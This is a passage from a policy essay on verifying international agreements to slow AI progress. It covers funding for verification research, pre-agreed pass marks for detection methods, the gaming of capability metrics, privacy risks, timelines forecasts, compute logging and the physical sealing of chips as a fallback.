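Lifland estimates that applying a 60-to-90-day wait to every model improvement from January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement. Domestic auditors could verify the waiting period with a company's cooperation, but an agreement with China would need methods that work even if a state tries to evade them.

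### Who will pay for the methods

Verification methods mature only if someone pays to build them and try to break them, so the progress described in the fourth premise isn't automatic. Companies have little reason to fund a method that might restrict them, and governments have little reason to fund one for an agreement that doesn't exist. Amodo, which builds verification hardware, says developers of verification tools need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can verify only one kind of claim.

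IFP proposes a US consortium to solve this problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would run it jointly with industry. The consortium would build prototypes, set up hardware testbeds for companies, government and nonprofits, and run prize competitions funded by philanthropists. It would also coordinate building a fully verifiable datacentre. Separately, the research agencies DARPA and NSF would set up their own verification programmes.

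IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its work, which is about 14% of the price of the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to developing prototypes. A US consortium would still have to let Chinese engineers examine and attack its equipment before China could trust the equipment. IFP also proposes that the two countries use their existing AI dialogue to prepare verification measures together.

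Legislators may not wait for these projects to finish. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI progress at some point, and warns that they will resort to a flawed mechanism if nobody has developed a good one by then.

### Agreeing on tests in advance

An entry test should specify the claim, the attackers' resources and the pass mark. For example, a classifier meant to detect hidden training might have to catch 59 out of 59 training jobs disguised by an independent team, the same standard suggested earlier for finding hidden datacentres. A test that allowed one miss would need 93 jobs to give the same confidence. The parties would also have to set a maximum number of false alarms and decide how often to repeat the test.

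Agreeing on this early helps because nobody yet knows whose violations the method will expose. In a similar argument for limits on AI research, IFP says that people who disagree about the danger may still agree on what to do if progress crosses a stated threshold.

Even with a written test, a government that opposed a wider regime could underfund the tests, challenge the results or keep demanding tests against stronger attacks. The treaty should therefore name the testers and give them a budget. A method that passes should enter the regime automatically unless a large majority of members votes against it. Members should also be able to suspend a method if someone breaks it later.

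Tests also favour whatever is easiest to measure. Pachocki proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lower score usually means a more capable model, but Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity also misses improvements made after the main training run.

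A regime that added only easily tested objects could count chips accurately but miss their most dangerous uses. To prevent this, the parties should first list the violations they fear most and the claims needed to rule each one out. Each time they added an object, they could then see which violations the regime still could not rule out.

Each new object also gives the verifier more information it could leak or misuse. A chip register reveals how much computing power a company owns, whereas a workload log can reveal what the company is researching. The MIRI draft also calls for monitoring where AI researchers work, which a government could use against people it dislikes. IFP recommends avoiding any regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. An entry test should therefore include an attempt to extract secrets through the verification system, and the treaty should forbid using its data for other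 purposes, such as trade policy.

### Before the methods are ready

Adding objects in stages takes time, and there may not be much. In its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. IFP cites company leaders who expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, and a simple forecast by the evaluator METR that AI will do more than 99% of it by 2032. Ansari estimates that secure on-chip methods would take until 2031–34, which would be too late under most of these forecasts.

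Development appears to be speeding up, although the forecasts are uncertain and the AI Futures Project also campaigns for a slowdown. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before.

The supply of chips will probably stay concentrated for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is unlikely to disperse in the next few years. They expect that as thresholds fall, hidden datacentres will become a problem before secret chip factories do, because even a small factory is easier to find. But every chip sold before tracking begins adds to the number that verifiers must later find, so a regime should start tracking new chips even if it is not yet ready to limit their use.

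Other proposals deal with the shortage of time differently. The MIRI draft would control many objects at once. It includes 26 of the 34 kinds of policy that Koopmanschap and Barten identify across the eight proposals. It would gather AI chips into monitored facilities, cap production and restrict access to cloud computing for countries outside the treaty. This leaves fewer gaps than adding objects gradually, but members would have to accept nearly everything at the start. A treaty that broad may take so long to negotiate that it loses its advantage in speed. Chatham House suggests a smaller combination of training thresholds, limits on what users can ask models to do, and checks on cloud customers. It expects evading all three to be much harder than evading one or two.

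Another approach is to collect evidence on every workload from the start. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log how all its chips' working hours are used, including who ran each job, on which model and for what purpose. Auditors would check the logs, and a later rule would cap the share of compute used for making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

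Dean and Larsen acknowledge their basic audit is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would face pressure to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15%, the most the cap allows, could be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. This would still be a large reduction for the company in their example, which starts at 64%. The method suits domestic regulators, who can punish false records. Between rival states, the logs would have the same weaknesses as other workload declarations.

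The remaining option is to use physical access where technology is missing, with inspectors sealing racks and confirming that chips are off. This is more intrusive and leaves less computing power for useful work. The MIRI draft includes it as a fallback, requiring operators to switch off any chips whose activity verifiers cannot establish and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off.

A staged regime should adopt the same fallback and set dates for it. For example, members could agree that inspectors would seal a fixed share of the chips at every large site if no method for distinguishing training from inference had passed its test by January 2028. The chips would stay sealed until a method passed, so the companies that owned them would have a strong reason to pay for the research.
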